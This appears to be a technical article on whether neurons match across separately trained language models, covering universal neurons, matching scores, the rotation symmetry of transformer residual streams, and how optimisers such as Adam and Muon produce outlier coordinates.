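It remains uncertain whether the share of universal neurons shrinks in larger models. The share drops from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium, but Pythia-160M has about the same share as GPT2-medium despite being much smaller. Gurnee and colleagues say that settling the question would take larger models trained from several seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at the next. Removing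 them significantly increased the loss, so they clearly matter to the model, though part of the effect may reflect the large weights that such neurons tend to have.

### Which neurons match

The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found were usually inactive and occasionally very active. They had large negative biases, and their inputs were strongly skewed, as one would expect from a detector for one specific property. The other neurons' inputs usually followed something close to a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated contributions would. Neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens were rarely universal and lay mostly in the first quarter of the network.

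Matched neurons tended to be in the same layer of each copy, and some kinds clustered at particular depths. The most common kind responded to a single word or part of a word and was usually in the first two layers. Some of these responded to one letter and, more weakly, to tokens starting with it; 18 of the 26 letters had a matched neuron of this kind. Neurons that tracked position in the text were also in early layers, while those that responded to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. Neurons for grammatical properties such as negation and plurals were spread through the whole network. Others responded to topics, such as places in Canada or medical text.

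In later layers, almost all universal neurons directly raised or lowered the probability of a set of next tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Neurons that raise probabilities became more common after about the halfway point, but neurons that lower them outnumbered them just before the output. This pattern was nearly identical in all five copies. The similarity is between whole populations of neurons, so it would hold even if few of these neurons had an exact partner in another copy.

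Many universal neurons had near duplicates in their own network, including 105 that responded to the token marking the start of a text. Gurnee and colleagues consider the possibility that the duplicates share a common feature but each also responds to different rare ones. The same could be true of partners in different networks, because common features dominate the correlation. If two neurons fire on the same 1% of tokens, and one also fires on a rare topic that makes up another 0.01%, their correlation is still 0.995. A strong match therefore shows that two neurons share their main feature, but gives little information about rare features that one of them may also carry.

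### Matches between different kinds of network

A correlation threshold is less useful when the networks differ in architecture or task. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared an image generator with several other vision models, using 1,600 generated images. Two units match if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours. A Rosetta neuron is a unit of the generator that has such a match in every other model. The method then groups near duplicates, so several units for faces or edges count as one concept.

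Because this rule depends only on rank, it will find pairs in any two networks. If the neighbours were random, the expected number of mutual pairs would be 5 × 5 = 25, however large the networks. The result is informative because a unit must have a match in every model. For a generator with 5,000 units and three other models, chance would produce 5,000 × (25/5,000)³, or about 0.0006 Rosetta neurons. This calculation assumes that accidental matches are independent between models, which is not true for features as generic as overall brightness.

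*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies the idea to much larger models. It gives examples of Rosetta neurons shared by three separately developed language models at each of several sizes, the largest being Pythia-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and OPT-13B. Some neurons therefore have counterparts across model families even at this size, but the examples don't establish what fraction do.

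### Scoring whole layers and the rotation test

Counts depend heavily on the threshold. An alternative is to score the whole layer by its average matched correlation, but a one-to-one assignment requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams removed that restriction with the *soft-matching score*, which Longon and colleagues define as follows. Let network A have N_A neurons and network B have N_B, and let ρ_ij be the correlation between neuron i of A and neuron j of B. Then

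score = max over P of Σ P_ij ρ_ij

where P is a table of non-negative weights in which every row sums to 1/N_A and every column to 1/N_B. Every neuron must use up its whole share, but it can split that share between several partners. Suppose A has two neurons and B has three:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each neuron in A has a share of 1/2 and each neuron in B a share of 1/3. The best arrangement gives 1/3 to the pair A1–B1, 1/3 to A2–B3, and splits B2 equally, with 1/6 from each neuron in A. The score is 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.77. If the layers have the same size, the score equals the average correlation of the best one-to-one matching. Unlike semi-matching, it gives the same result in both directions and counts the neurons that nobody would choose as a partner. (Longon and colleagues also apply it to dictionary latents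 in place of neurons.)

A high score still doesn't show that the neurons themselves matter, because any two sets of axes for similar activations may correlate to some extent. The *rotation test* checks this. Its steps, in the version that de Varda and colleagues describe, are:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations X and Y.
2. Match the neurons on one part of the inputs and compute their average correlation on another part.
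3. Multiply X by a random rotation, then match and score again. Repeat this with several rotations and average the results.
4. Compare the two scores.

The rotation removes no information about the inputs. If the original axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same on average. A drop means that X's neurons resemble Y's more than random directions in the same space do. De Varda and colleagues also search for the rotation with the highest score, which estimates the closest match to Y that any set of axes for X could give.

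How far the score falls after rotation depends on how activity is spread across directions, as well as on how well the neurons match. If two layers of 4,096 neurons matched perfectly, neuron for neuron, and their activity was uncorrelated and equally large in all directions, a random rotation would reduce the average best correlation from 1 to about 0.06. In trained networks, a few directions carry most of the activity, and almost every rotated axis includes part of each of them, so the rotated score stays much higher. The test therefore subtracts the similarity due to those directions, which is also the kind that weight matching mainly finds.

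In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for shared axes in convolutional networks and in recordings from several brain systems. They found consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. De Varda and colleagues add that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in these vision and hearing networks than in language models, where they tested the coordinates of the residual stream.

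The result is consistent with the low counts in GPT2. The score is an average, so it can fall after rotation even if most neurons have no one-to-one counterpart. If one neuron in fifty has an excess correlation of 0.5 and the rest have none, the score drops by 0.01, which a large enough sample will detect reliably. A drop also doesn't show that each shared axis represents a single feature. If two networks both tilt their cat and car features 45 degrees from the neuron axes in the same direction, their neurons match perfectly and rotating one network lowers the score, even though neither network has a neuron for cat alone.

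### What an unmatched neuron can mean

Rotation and superposition can leave neurons unmatched even when networks share their features. So if about 99% of GPT2-medium's neurons are not universal, it doesn't follow that 99% of its features are specific to one run. Li and colleagues made a similar inference when they described their unmatched neurons as rare features that not every network learns, though this may be true of some of them.

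Longon and colleagues work out two cases, assuming that the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. The first extends the tilted cat and car to n features: if one network has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes n of them equally in each neuron, the correlation falls to 1/√n, or 0.5 for four features. In the second, both networks store two features per neuron but pair them differently. Network A has neurons for features (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and network B for (2, 3), (4, 5), (6, 7) and so on. Every neuron shares one of its two features with its best partner, so the correlation is

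(1/√2) × (1/√2) = 0.5

At a threshold of "above 0.5", none of these neurons has a counterpart, even though both networks represent the same features. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 would make all of them match.

The small networks that Longon and colleagues trained on 64 artificial features gave similar results. Even on the features that both seeds had learned, almost every neuron's best match was below 0.5. With 32 neurons, both seeds represented nearly all 64 features, so the poor matches came only from how the features were arranged across neurons. Matches were also poor with eight neurons, but there the two seeds shared fewer learned features, and some features in one network were missing from the other.

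## Why a transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model

The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream do not pass through an activation function, unlike the hidden neurons counted in GPT2. The blocks multiply the stream by weight matrices, add to it and normalise it. These steps all work equally well in rotated coordinates, so two copies of a transformer can compute exactly the same function even if no coordinate of one stream resembles any coordinate of the other.

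### Reading and writing through linear maps

Write h for the residual stream at one token, a vector of d numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, a column of the embedding matrix E. Each block then updates it:

h ← h + W_out g(W_in N(h))

Here N normalises the vector, W_in reads from it, g transforms what was read, and W_out writes the result back. The function g is GELU in a feed-forward block and the attention computation, which also uses other tokens, in an attention block. After the last block, the model computes U N(h), which gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

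Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking language models, prove that multiplying one orthogonal matrix O into all of these weights leaves the output unchanged. The new weights are

E′ = OE,  W_out′ = OW_out,  W_in′ = W_inOᵀ,  U′ = UOᵀ

and any bias that a block adds to the stream is also multiplied by O. The proof follows the vector through the model. The stream now starts as Oh instead of h. Suppose for the moment that N(Oh) = O N(h). The first block then computes W_inOᵀO N(h), which equals W_in N(h) because OᵀO is the identity. So g receives the same input as before and produces the same output, and W_out′ writes O times the old result z. The stream becomes Oh + Oz = O(h + z), which is the old stream rotated by O. The same argument covers every later block, and U′ removes the rotation at the end.

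Since g receives the same input, every hidden neuron in the rotated copy has the same activation as its counterpart in the original, so the two correlate at 1. A rotated residual stream therefore can't explain why so few hidden neurons in GPT2-medium were universal. Rotation does affect comparisons of the stream's own coordinates. It also affects weight matching, because it changes each hidden neuron's input and output weights.

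### Folding normalisation into the weights

The proof assumed that N commutes with O. RMSNorm, the normalisation in many recent language models, divides the vector by its root mean square:

N(h) = h / rms(h),  where rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, and O preserves length. So N(Oh) = Oh / rms(Oh) = Oh / rms(h) = O N(h).

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γᵢ. Unequal gains stretch the vector along the coordinate axes, so this step does not commute with a general rotation. But the next operation is always a matrix multiplication, so its weights can absorb the gains. Replacing W_in with W_in diag(γ) and setting the gains to 1 does not change what the model computes.

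LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling and has learned gains α and offsets β. Ashkboos and colleagues write the subtraction as a matrix, M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. With the definition of N above,

LayerNorm(h) = diag(α) N(Mh) + β

The gains and offsets can be folded into the next block's weights and bias, and M into the matrices that write to the stream, so that ME replaces E and MW_out replaces W_out in every block. Each vector added to the stream then has a mean of zero, so the stream does too, and the next normalisation no longer needs to subtract the mean. This changes the stream but not the output, because every block already removed the mean before reading the stream.

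Folding the gains into the weight matrices does affect loss barriers, because averaging the folded weights of two models gives a different result from averaging their gains and weight matrices separately. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the result for LayerNorm models as a variant of linear mode connectivity.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the symmetry on a trained language model. Its RMSNorm had a single gain shared by all coordinates, so they didn't need to fold separate gains into the weights first. They multiplied random orthogonal matrices into the weights and measured the test loss, which was about 3.02 before the rotation. The loss rose slightly on average, but by far less than it varies between seeds.

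### An example in two dimensions

Take a model with a two-dimensional stream and one hidden ReLU neuron. A token has the embedding (1, 7), whose root mean square is 5. The neuron has input weights (−1, 1) and the gains are (2, 1), so the folded input weights are (−2, 1). Now rotate everything by about 53 degrees with

O = [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows.

| Step | Original | Rotated |
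| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (1, 7) | (−5, 5) |
| After RMSNorm | (0.2, 1.4) | (−1, 1) |
| Neuron's input weights | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| Neuron's activation | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron's output weights | (4, −2) | (4, 2) |
| Stream after the block | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |
| After the final RMSNorm | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| Weights for one next token | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Logit | 4 | 4 |

The neuron's activation and the logit are the same in both models, although the stream's coordinates differ. The models would not be equivalent if the gains had not been folded into the weights. The rotated input weights would then be (−1.4, −0.2), the gains would turn (−1, 1) into (−2, 1), and the neuron's activation would be 2.6 instead of 1.

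### Why all blocks share one rotation

In a plain network, each hidden layer can have its own permutation. A transformer's skip connections rule this out for the residual stream, because each block adds its output to a vector that earlier blocks have written. If the stream is rotated by O₁ and a block's output is rotated by O₂, the sum is O₁h + O₂z, which is generally not a rotation of h + z. In the example, adding the unrotated output (4, −2) to the rotated stream (−5, 5) gives (−1, 3) instead of (−1, 7), and the logit falls from 4 to about 3.58.

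Using different rotations at different layers requires an extra matrix, O₂O₁ᵀ, on the skip connection to convert the stream from one set of coordinates to the other. No existing weight matrix can absorb it, so the result is no longer a standard transformer.

Theus and colleagues show that O can also have more rows than columns, as long as the columns are orthonormal. It then places the d-dimensional stream inside a wider one, and the function stays the same if the reading weights correct for the larger number of coordinates in the root mean square. Two transformers can therefore compute the same function with streams of different widths, and then their coordinates can't be matched one to one.

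### SliceGPT

Ashkboos and colleagues use the symmetry to make models smaller. They rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm, run sample text through the model, and record the stream's activations. They then compute the principal components of these activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the activity lies along them, and rotate the stream so that these directions become its coordinates. The last coordinates carry very little activity, so the researchers delete them along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. They had planned to use a single rotation, but the components differed between blocks, so they used one rotation per block and accepted the extra matrix on each skip connection.

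The rotations don't change the model's function, so any loss in performance comes from the deletion. Deleting 25% of the coordinates raised OPT 66B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.33 to 9.68 and Llama-2 70B's from 3.32 to 4.60. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. On a set of question-answering and reasoning tasks, OPT 66B kept 99% of its original performance, Llama-2 70B kept 96%, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 87%. Some further training raised Llama-2 70B to 99% and Phi-2 to 90%.

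Ashkboos and colleagues also tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms, without rotating first. Perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. The two methods use different criteria to choose what to delete, so the rotation may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the comparison suggests that many directions can be removed from a trained stream with little harm to the model, and that few of them lie along single coordinates.

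### Symmetries inside the blocks

O acts on the stream between blocks. The vectors inside a block have their own symmetries, which depend on the block's operations. In a feed-forward block, GELU acts on each hidden neuron separately, so the neurons can only be permuted, for the reason given earlier for ReLU. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing models at lower precision, inserts a rotation after the activation function and undoes it in the next matrix, but the weights before the function can't fully absorb that rotation.

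Attention is less restrictive. In each head, a token's normalised stream vector x produces a query q = W_Q x, and the tokens it can attend to produce keys k = W_K x and values v = W_V x from their own vectors. The dot product q·k determines how much weight each value receives, and W_O writes the weighted sum of the values to the stream. No function acts on the single coordinates of q, k or v. For any invertible matrix Λ, replacing W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by (Λ⁻¹)ᵀW_K changes the queries and keys but not their dot products:

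(Λq)·((Λ⁻¹)ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀ(Λ⁻¹)ᵀk = q·k

Similarly, ΛW_V and W_OΛ⁻¹ have the same product as W_V and W_O. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives both symmetries for rotations. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that covers all invertible maps. According to the theorem, these maps and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of a standard attention layer if the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product.

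| Part of the transformer | What can change without affecting the output |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden layer of a feed-forward block with GELU | Order of the neurons (permutation) |
| Residual stream, with normalisation folded | One orthogonal map for the whole model |
| Query-key product in each head | Any invertible map, without rotary position embeddings |
| Value-output product in each head | Any invertible map |
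| Heads in an attention layer | Order of the heads |

Rotations alone leave a lot of freedom. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, count 580,608 free parameters for the rotations inside the heads of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, about 0.5% of its total. The model has 144 heads with two rotations each, and each rotation acts on 64 coordinates, which gives it 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 free parameters. A rotation of the 768-dimensional residual stream adds another 294,528.

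An invertible map can stretch some directions more than others, so angles between keys can change even though the model's function does not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Angles in the residual stream are safer to compare, because orthogonal maps preserve them and changes inside the heads do not affect the stream.

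### How rotary position embeddings restrict attention

Many recent models encode word order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The attention score becomes qᵀR k, where R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because R is between the two copies of Λ, they cancel only if Λ commutes with R at every distance.

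Most invertible maps fail this condition. For example, if q = (1, 0), k = (0, 1), and Λ doubles the first coordinate of the query and halves that of the key, the query becomes (2, 0) and the key stays the same, so their dot product stays 0. But if the distance between the tokens rotates the key by 90 degrees to (−1, 0), the score is −1 with the original query and −2 with the stretched one.

A rotation within a pair does commute with R, and so does scaling both coordinates of the pair by the same factor. *FPTQuant* (2025) points out that a reflection does not. *WUSH-KV* (2026) adds that when all the pairs rotate at different speeds, no transformation that mixes pairs commutes with R. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) concludes that a head with D coordinates therefore has D free parameters in its query-key product instead of D², or 128 instead of 16,384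 when D = 128.

Two other common designs further restrict the allowed transformations. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, so they must share the same transformation. Some models also normalise queries and keys with a learned gain for each coordinate. *WUSH-KV* shows that the remaining transformations must then preserve length and commute with the gains. If the gains within each pair differ, the only transformation left is to flip the sign of whole pairs.

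RoPE doesn't restrict O, because it acts on the queries and keys only after W_Q and W_K compute them from the residual stream, and the Oᵀ in those matrices has already cancelled the rotation by then. RoPE also doesn't restrict the invertible maps in the value-output product, because it doesn't act on the values.

### What permutation matching finds in a rotated copy

Suppose a model's residual stream has 512 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and we rotate a copy of it by a random rotation matrix O. The correlation between coordinate i of the copy and coordinate j of the original is then O_ij, so the best match for coordinate i is the original coordinate with the largest entry in row i of O.

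Each row of a random orthogonal matrix is a random vector of length 1. Drawing 512 numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling them produces such a vector, so each entry has a standard deviation of about 1/√512, or 0.044. The largest of 512 draws is on average about three standard deviations above zero, which gives a correlation of about 0.13 (or 0.14 if negative correlations count). The best single partner therefore predicts less than 2% of a coordinate's variance, even though all 512 coordinates together predict it perfectly. A permutation can't improve on that 2% on average, because it must also give every coordinate a different partner.

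The two-dimensional example understates this loss, because in two dimensions every row of the rotation matrix has at least one entry of size 0.71 or more. A trained stream has a few dominant directions, which keep scores high in the rotation test and would usually raise the best match above 0.13.

The rotated copy has the same geometry as the original (claim (b)) but not the same neurons (claim (a)), so a poor match between the stream coordinates of two seeds is no evidence that the seeds learned different features. The symmetry does not show that they learned the same features either, because another training run may not end at a rotated copy of the first model.

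Yao and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that any quantity that changes under such a transformation is a property of the particular weights and not of the function the model computes. They accept the objection that training produces one specific set of weights, whose coordinates are a fact about the model people use. But they reply that a finding about those coordinates must recur across seeds before anyone can generalise it beyond a single run. It could recur, because training may favour some coordinates over others even though the architecture has this symmetry.

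## Why trained residual streams still favour some coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that in large language models a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that these are the same coordinates whatever text the model is given. If training preserved the architecture's rotation symmetry, no coordinate would stand out, because a feature in a random direction would contribute about 1/√d of its strength to each of the d coordinates, which is 3% when d = 1,280. Something in training must therefore single these coordinates out. If it does so in every run, permutation matching can use at least a few coordinates.

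### The kurtosis test

Elhage and colleagues (2023) counted these outliers, which they defined as values with a magnitude above 6, in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates (1.6% to 4.7%) produced at least one outlier.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used a measure that needs no threshold. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's activation vector h, with μ the mean of its coordinates, it is

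kurtosis(h) = average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (hᵢ − μ)²]²

where both averages run over the d coordinates. Elhage and colleagues then averaged the result over many tokens.

The neutral value is 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. If no coordinate is special, each feature should point in a random direction, whose coordinates are rescaled draws from a normal distribution. An activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, so its coordinates should also look normally distributed, because weighted sums of normal variables are normal. At the other extreme, a vector with all its activity on one coordinate has a kurtosis of about d, or 1,280 here.

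The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, which shows that some coordinates are special. When Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts. However, a kurtosis of 3 does not show that no coordinates are special, because it would also be 3 if every coordinate carried its own feature and the features' strengths followed a normal distribution. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be absent most of the time.

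### Normalisation, rounding and the rotated training runs

LayerNorm was one possible cause, since its mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and its activations had, if anything, slightly heavier tails.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might do better to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. The rotated copy described in the previous section had almost the same loss as the original, which is evidence against this explanation for the forward pass. But rounding could still affect the gradients during training.

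To test that, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. The first applied one shared rotation to every read and its inverse to every write, so the blocks all computed in the same coordinates but the stream used different ones. The second used an independent rotation for each read and each write. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, so transformers don't need a favoured set of coordinates to train well.

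In both models, the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the activations after the rotation, just before they entered the feed-forward weights. With the shared rotation, the heavy tails returned and looked much like those of the ordinary model. The model with independent rotations had only small tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore appear in the coordinates in which the blocks' weights are stored, and they grow large only when many blocks share those coordinates.

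Elhage and colleagues concluded that the optimiser, Adam, was the strongest source of dependence on coordinates left after their other tests. Adam adjusts the step size for each stored weight separately. They called this conclusion provisional because another mechanism could also have contributed.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Plain gradient descent updates the weights w by w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η the learning rate. If we describe the weights in rotated coordinates, w′ = Rw, the gradient becomes Rg, and the update gives

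w′ − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that rotating the parameter space before training with stochastic gradient descent only rotates the resulting weights. They note that this also holds with momentum.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

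w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

with a separate division for each weight and a tiny constant ε. On the first step this divides each gradient by its own size, so every weight moves by about η, and only the gradient's sign matters. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, use this sign-only rule as a simplified Adam and prove which solution it reaches in linear regression.

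In a small example, a neuron with two weights, both starting at zero, must learn to output 1 for the input (3, 1). Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the input and ends at (0.3, 0.1). The sign rule changes both weights equally and ends at (0.25, 0.25). If the input is rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 2.83), gradient descent ends at (0.14, 0.28), which is the same rotation of its first solution. The sign rule ends at (0.24, 0.24), which becomes (0.33, 0) when rotated back. So under the sign rule, the neuron uses both original inputs equally when trained in the original coordinates, but only the first when trained in the rotated ones.

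Rotating the residual stream also rotates the model's weights. With a single-gain normalisation, if two runs of gradient descent start from rotated copies of the same weights and use the same data, their weights remain rotated copies at every step. Initial weights usually come from the same normal distribution in every coordinate, so all rotations of a starting point are equally likely, and so are all rotations of the result. Gradient descent therefore can't favour particular coordinates except by chance.

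Adam does not preserve this symmetry, but it does preserve a smaller one. Reordering the stream's coordinates, or flipping the signs of some of them, reorders or flips Adam's updates in the same way. An outlier may therefore appear at different coordinates in different runs, so matching still requires finding which coordinates correspond. With RMSNorm, matching should also allow for sign flips, because a coordinate in one network may correspond to the negative of a coordinate in the other.

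### Training with other optimisers

Kaul and colleagues tested the optimiser directly, on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. All five models in this comparison had a single-gain RMSNorm and a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little weight to every token:

| Optimiser | Perplexity | Mean kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 25.3 | 5.0 |
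| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

RMSProp also divides by a running average of each weight's squared gradient. SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam, so its lack of outliers isn't just a sign of poor training. A 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories shows the same contrast. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

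Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed without the outliers. It gives each parameter a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q, multiplies the gradient by Q, computes Adam's step in those coordinates, and rotates the step back with Qᵀ. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 at the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 at other tokens. Perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

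But the optimiser was not the only cause. Even with OrthoAdam, giving the normalisation a separate gain for each coordinate raised the mean kurtosis from 3.0 to 380.9, although Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can also appear without such gains. Restoring the ordinary softmax raised kurtosis to 323.0, and in longer runs those outliers were mostly at the first token. The effect of softmax is harder to explain, because it acts on attention scores, which stay the same when the stream rotates. The further mechanism that Elhage and colleagues could not exclude therefore remains possible.

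He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, attribute extreme outliers to normalisation and Adam acting together. They found that outliers are largest in layers where the activation vectors for different inputs point in nearly the same direction. They derive an identity which implies that, when activation vectors are this similar, either a few coordinates are very large or many coordinates are correlated with one another. A rotation can turn one pattern into the other, so the similarity alone doesn't determine which occurs. In their experiments, which one occurred depended on whether the optimiser scaled each weight separately.

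Their kurtosis uses each coordinate's root mean square over many inputs, so its minimum is 1 and the neutral value of 3 doesn't apply. Switching a 125-million-parameter model from AdamW, the common variant of Adam, to SOAP reduced average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. SOAP also runs AdamW in rotated coordinates, but it derives the rotation from the gradients. Changing the architecture also reduced kurtosis. At 7 billion parameters, a block without the usual normalisation layers kept peak kurtosis below 10, compared with over 600 for the standard design, at about the same loss.

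Other changes to the architecture have been less successful. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the information that determines the output. It reports that the usual start-token outlier reappeared in a fixed coordinate of that channel, and that pressure to make the channel sparse only strengthened the outlier.

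### What Adam gains from its coordinates

Adam's choice of coordinates affects learning, so the outliers may not be a pure accident. Maes and colleagues rotated the gradients, let Adam compute its step and rotated the step back, much as OrthoAdam does. A random rotation of all the weights together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and that of a small vision transformer by 96%, but made little difference to a ResNet-50. Rotations within single layers did less harm, and rotations among the weights leading into the same neuron did none.

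This fits the rotated training runs of Elhage and colleagues better than it may seem. Rotating the stream mixes a hidden neuron's input weights only with one another. In matrices that write to the stream, however, the rotation mixes weights leading to different coordinates. Adam may therefore benefit from the coordinates in which the weights as a whole are stored without needing those of the stream.

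Maes and colleagues also improved Adam's performance by rotating each layer's coordinates to the singular directions of its gradient. In the published version of the paper, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) identify how close the update is to an orthogonal matrix as a promising indicator of how well Adam performs in given coordinates. Muon makes the update orthogonal by design.

### Muon commutes with rotations

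Muon collects the gradients of a weight matrix into a momentum matrix M, writes its singular value decomposition as M = UΣVᵀ, and uses

Muon(M) = UVᵀ

as the update. It keeps the singular directions but makes all the singular values equal. Suppose an orthogonal matrix O rotates the stream. A matrix that writes to the stream becomes OW, its gradients are multiplied by O, and so is their running sum M. Since OU still has perpendicular columns of length 1, the decomposition of OM is (OU)ΣVᵀ, and

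Muon(OM) = OUVᵀ = O·Muon(M)

For a matrix that reads from the stream, M becomes MOᵀ = UΣ(OV)ᵀ, and the update becomes UVᵀOᵀ. In both cases the update rotates with the weights, as in gradient descent. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few Newton–Schulz steps that use matrix products such as MMᵀM. Replacing M by OM gives O·MMᵀM, so the approximation also commutes with rotations, apart from rounding.

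Models trained with Muon usually still use Adam for some parameters. In *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026), AdamW handles the embeddings, output heads, biases and normalisation parameters. The embeddings write directly to the residual stream and the output head reads from it, so Adam can still favour coordinates at both ends. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveys leading language models and finds that every disclosed optimiser is a variant of Adam or Muon, and that the Muon runs use AdamW for at least the biases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. *AF-Muon* (2026) removes AdamW altogether for models that share one matrix between input and output. On protein sequences, it reached a lower validation loss than the usual mix of Muon and AdamW in all three seeds, but this comparison did not measure outliers.

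Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurement in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. Their models had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. The difference can't be attributed to Muon alone, because the recipe also used a single-gain RMSNorm and a learned projection of the embeddings. These additions fit the earlier results, since gains and embeddings can still make some coordinates special after Muon has replaced Adam elsewhere.

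Fine-tuning with Muon has a much smaller effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that activation kurtosis was only slightly lower than with Adam on four benchmarks. We should expect this if pre-training has already established the favoured coordinates, because an optimiser that treats all directions alike has no particular tendency to move activity away from them.

### Breaking a symmetry on purpose

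Adam breaks the residual stream's rotation symmetry as a side effect. Silverstein and colleagues deliberately broke a different rotation symmetry, inside the attention heads. They added random, untrained biases to the queries and values, drew new ones for every training batch, and used the average biases after training. They were mainly interested in an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which treats training as frictionless motion. If that symmetry is intact, some of the motion can go into rotations that don't reduce the loss.

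The best validation loss from two seeds of a 124-million-parameter model improved from 3.93 to 3.35 with ECD, from 3.84 to 3.67 with SGD and momentum, and from 3.49 to 3.33 with SOAP. With AdamW it worsened from 3.38 to 3.53. This pattern is consistent with AdamW already breaking the symmetry, but the samples are small. The gain for ECD shrank to about 0.03 when the feed-forward blocks used GELU instead of an activation function with learned slopes.

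The average query bias was 0.5 in every coordinate, which gives all runs a common direction in each head. A model can make a token attract more attention by aligning its key with that direction. Silverstein and colleagues analysed twelve ECD models, covering four seeds. In all of them, words that start sentences were more common among the tokens whose keys were most aligned with the direction than among the least aligned. Separate runs therefore used the imposed direction for similar purposes. However, this special direction is a diagonal with equal components in every coordinate, not one of the axes.

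### Special axes and features on axes

Outlier coordinates show that some axes of the stream are special. Matching features by permutation requires features to lie on axes, and neither claim implies the other. A coordinate that is always at 100 produces a high kurtosis but carries no information about the input. Kaul and colleagues suspect that real outliers are like this, since the same coordinates are large for every text. They propose that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimiser with no meaningful feature behind them. This remains a hypothesis, because a coordinate can have a large constant part and still vary usefully with the input.

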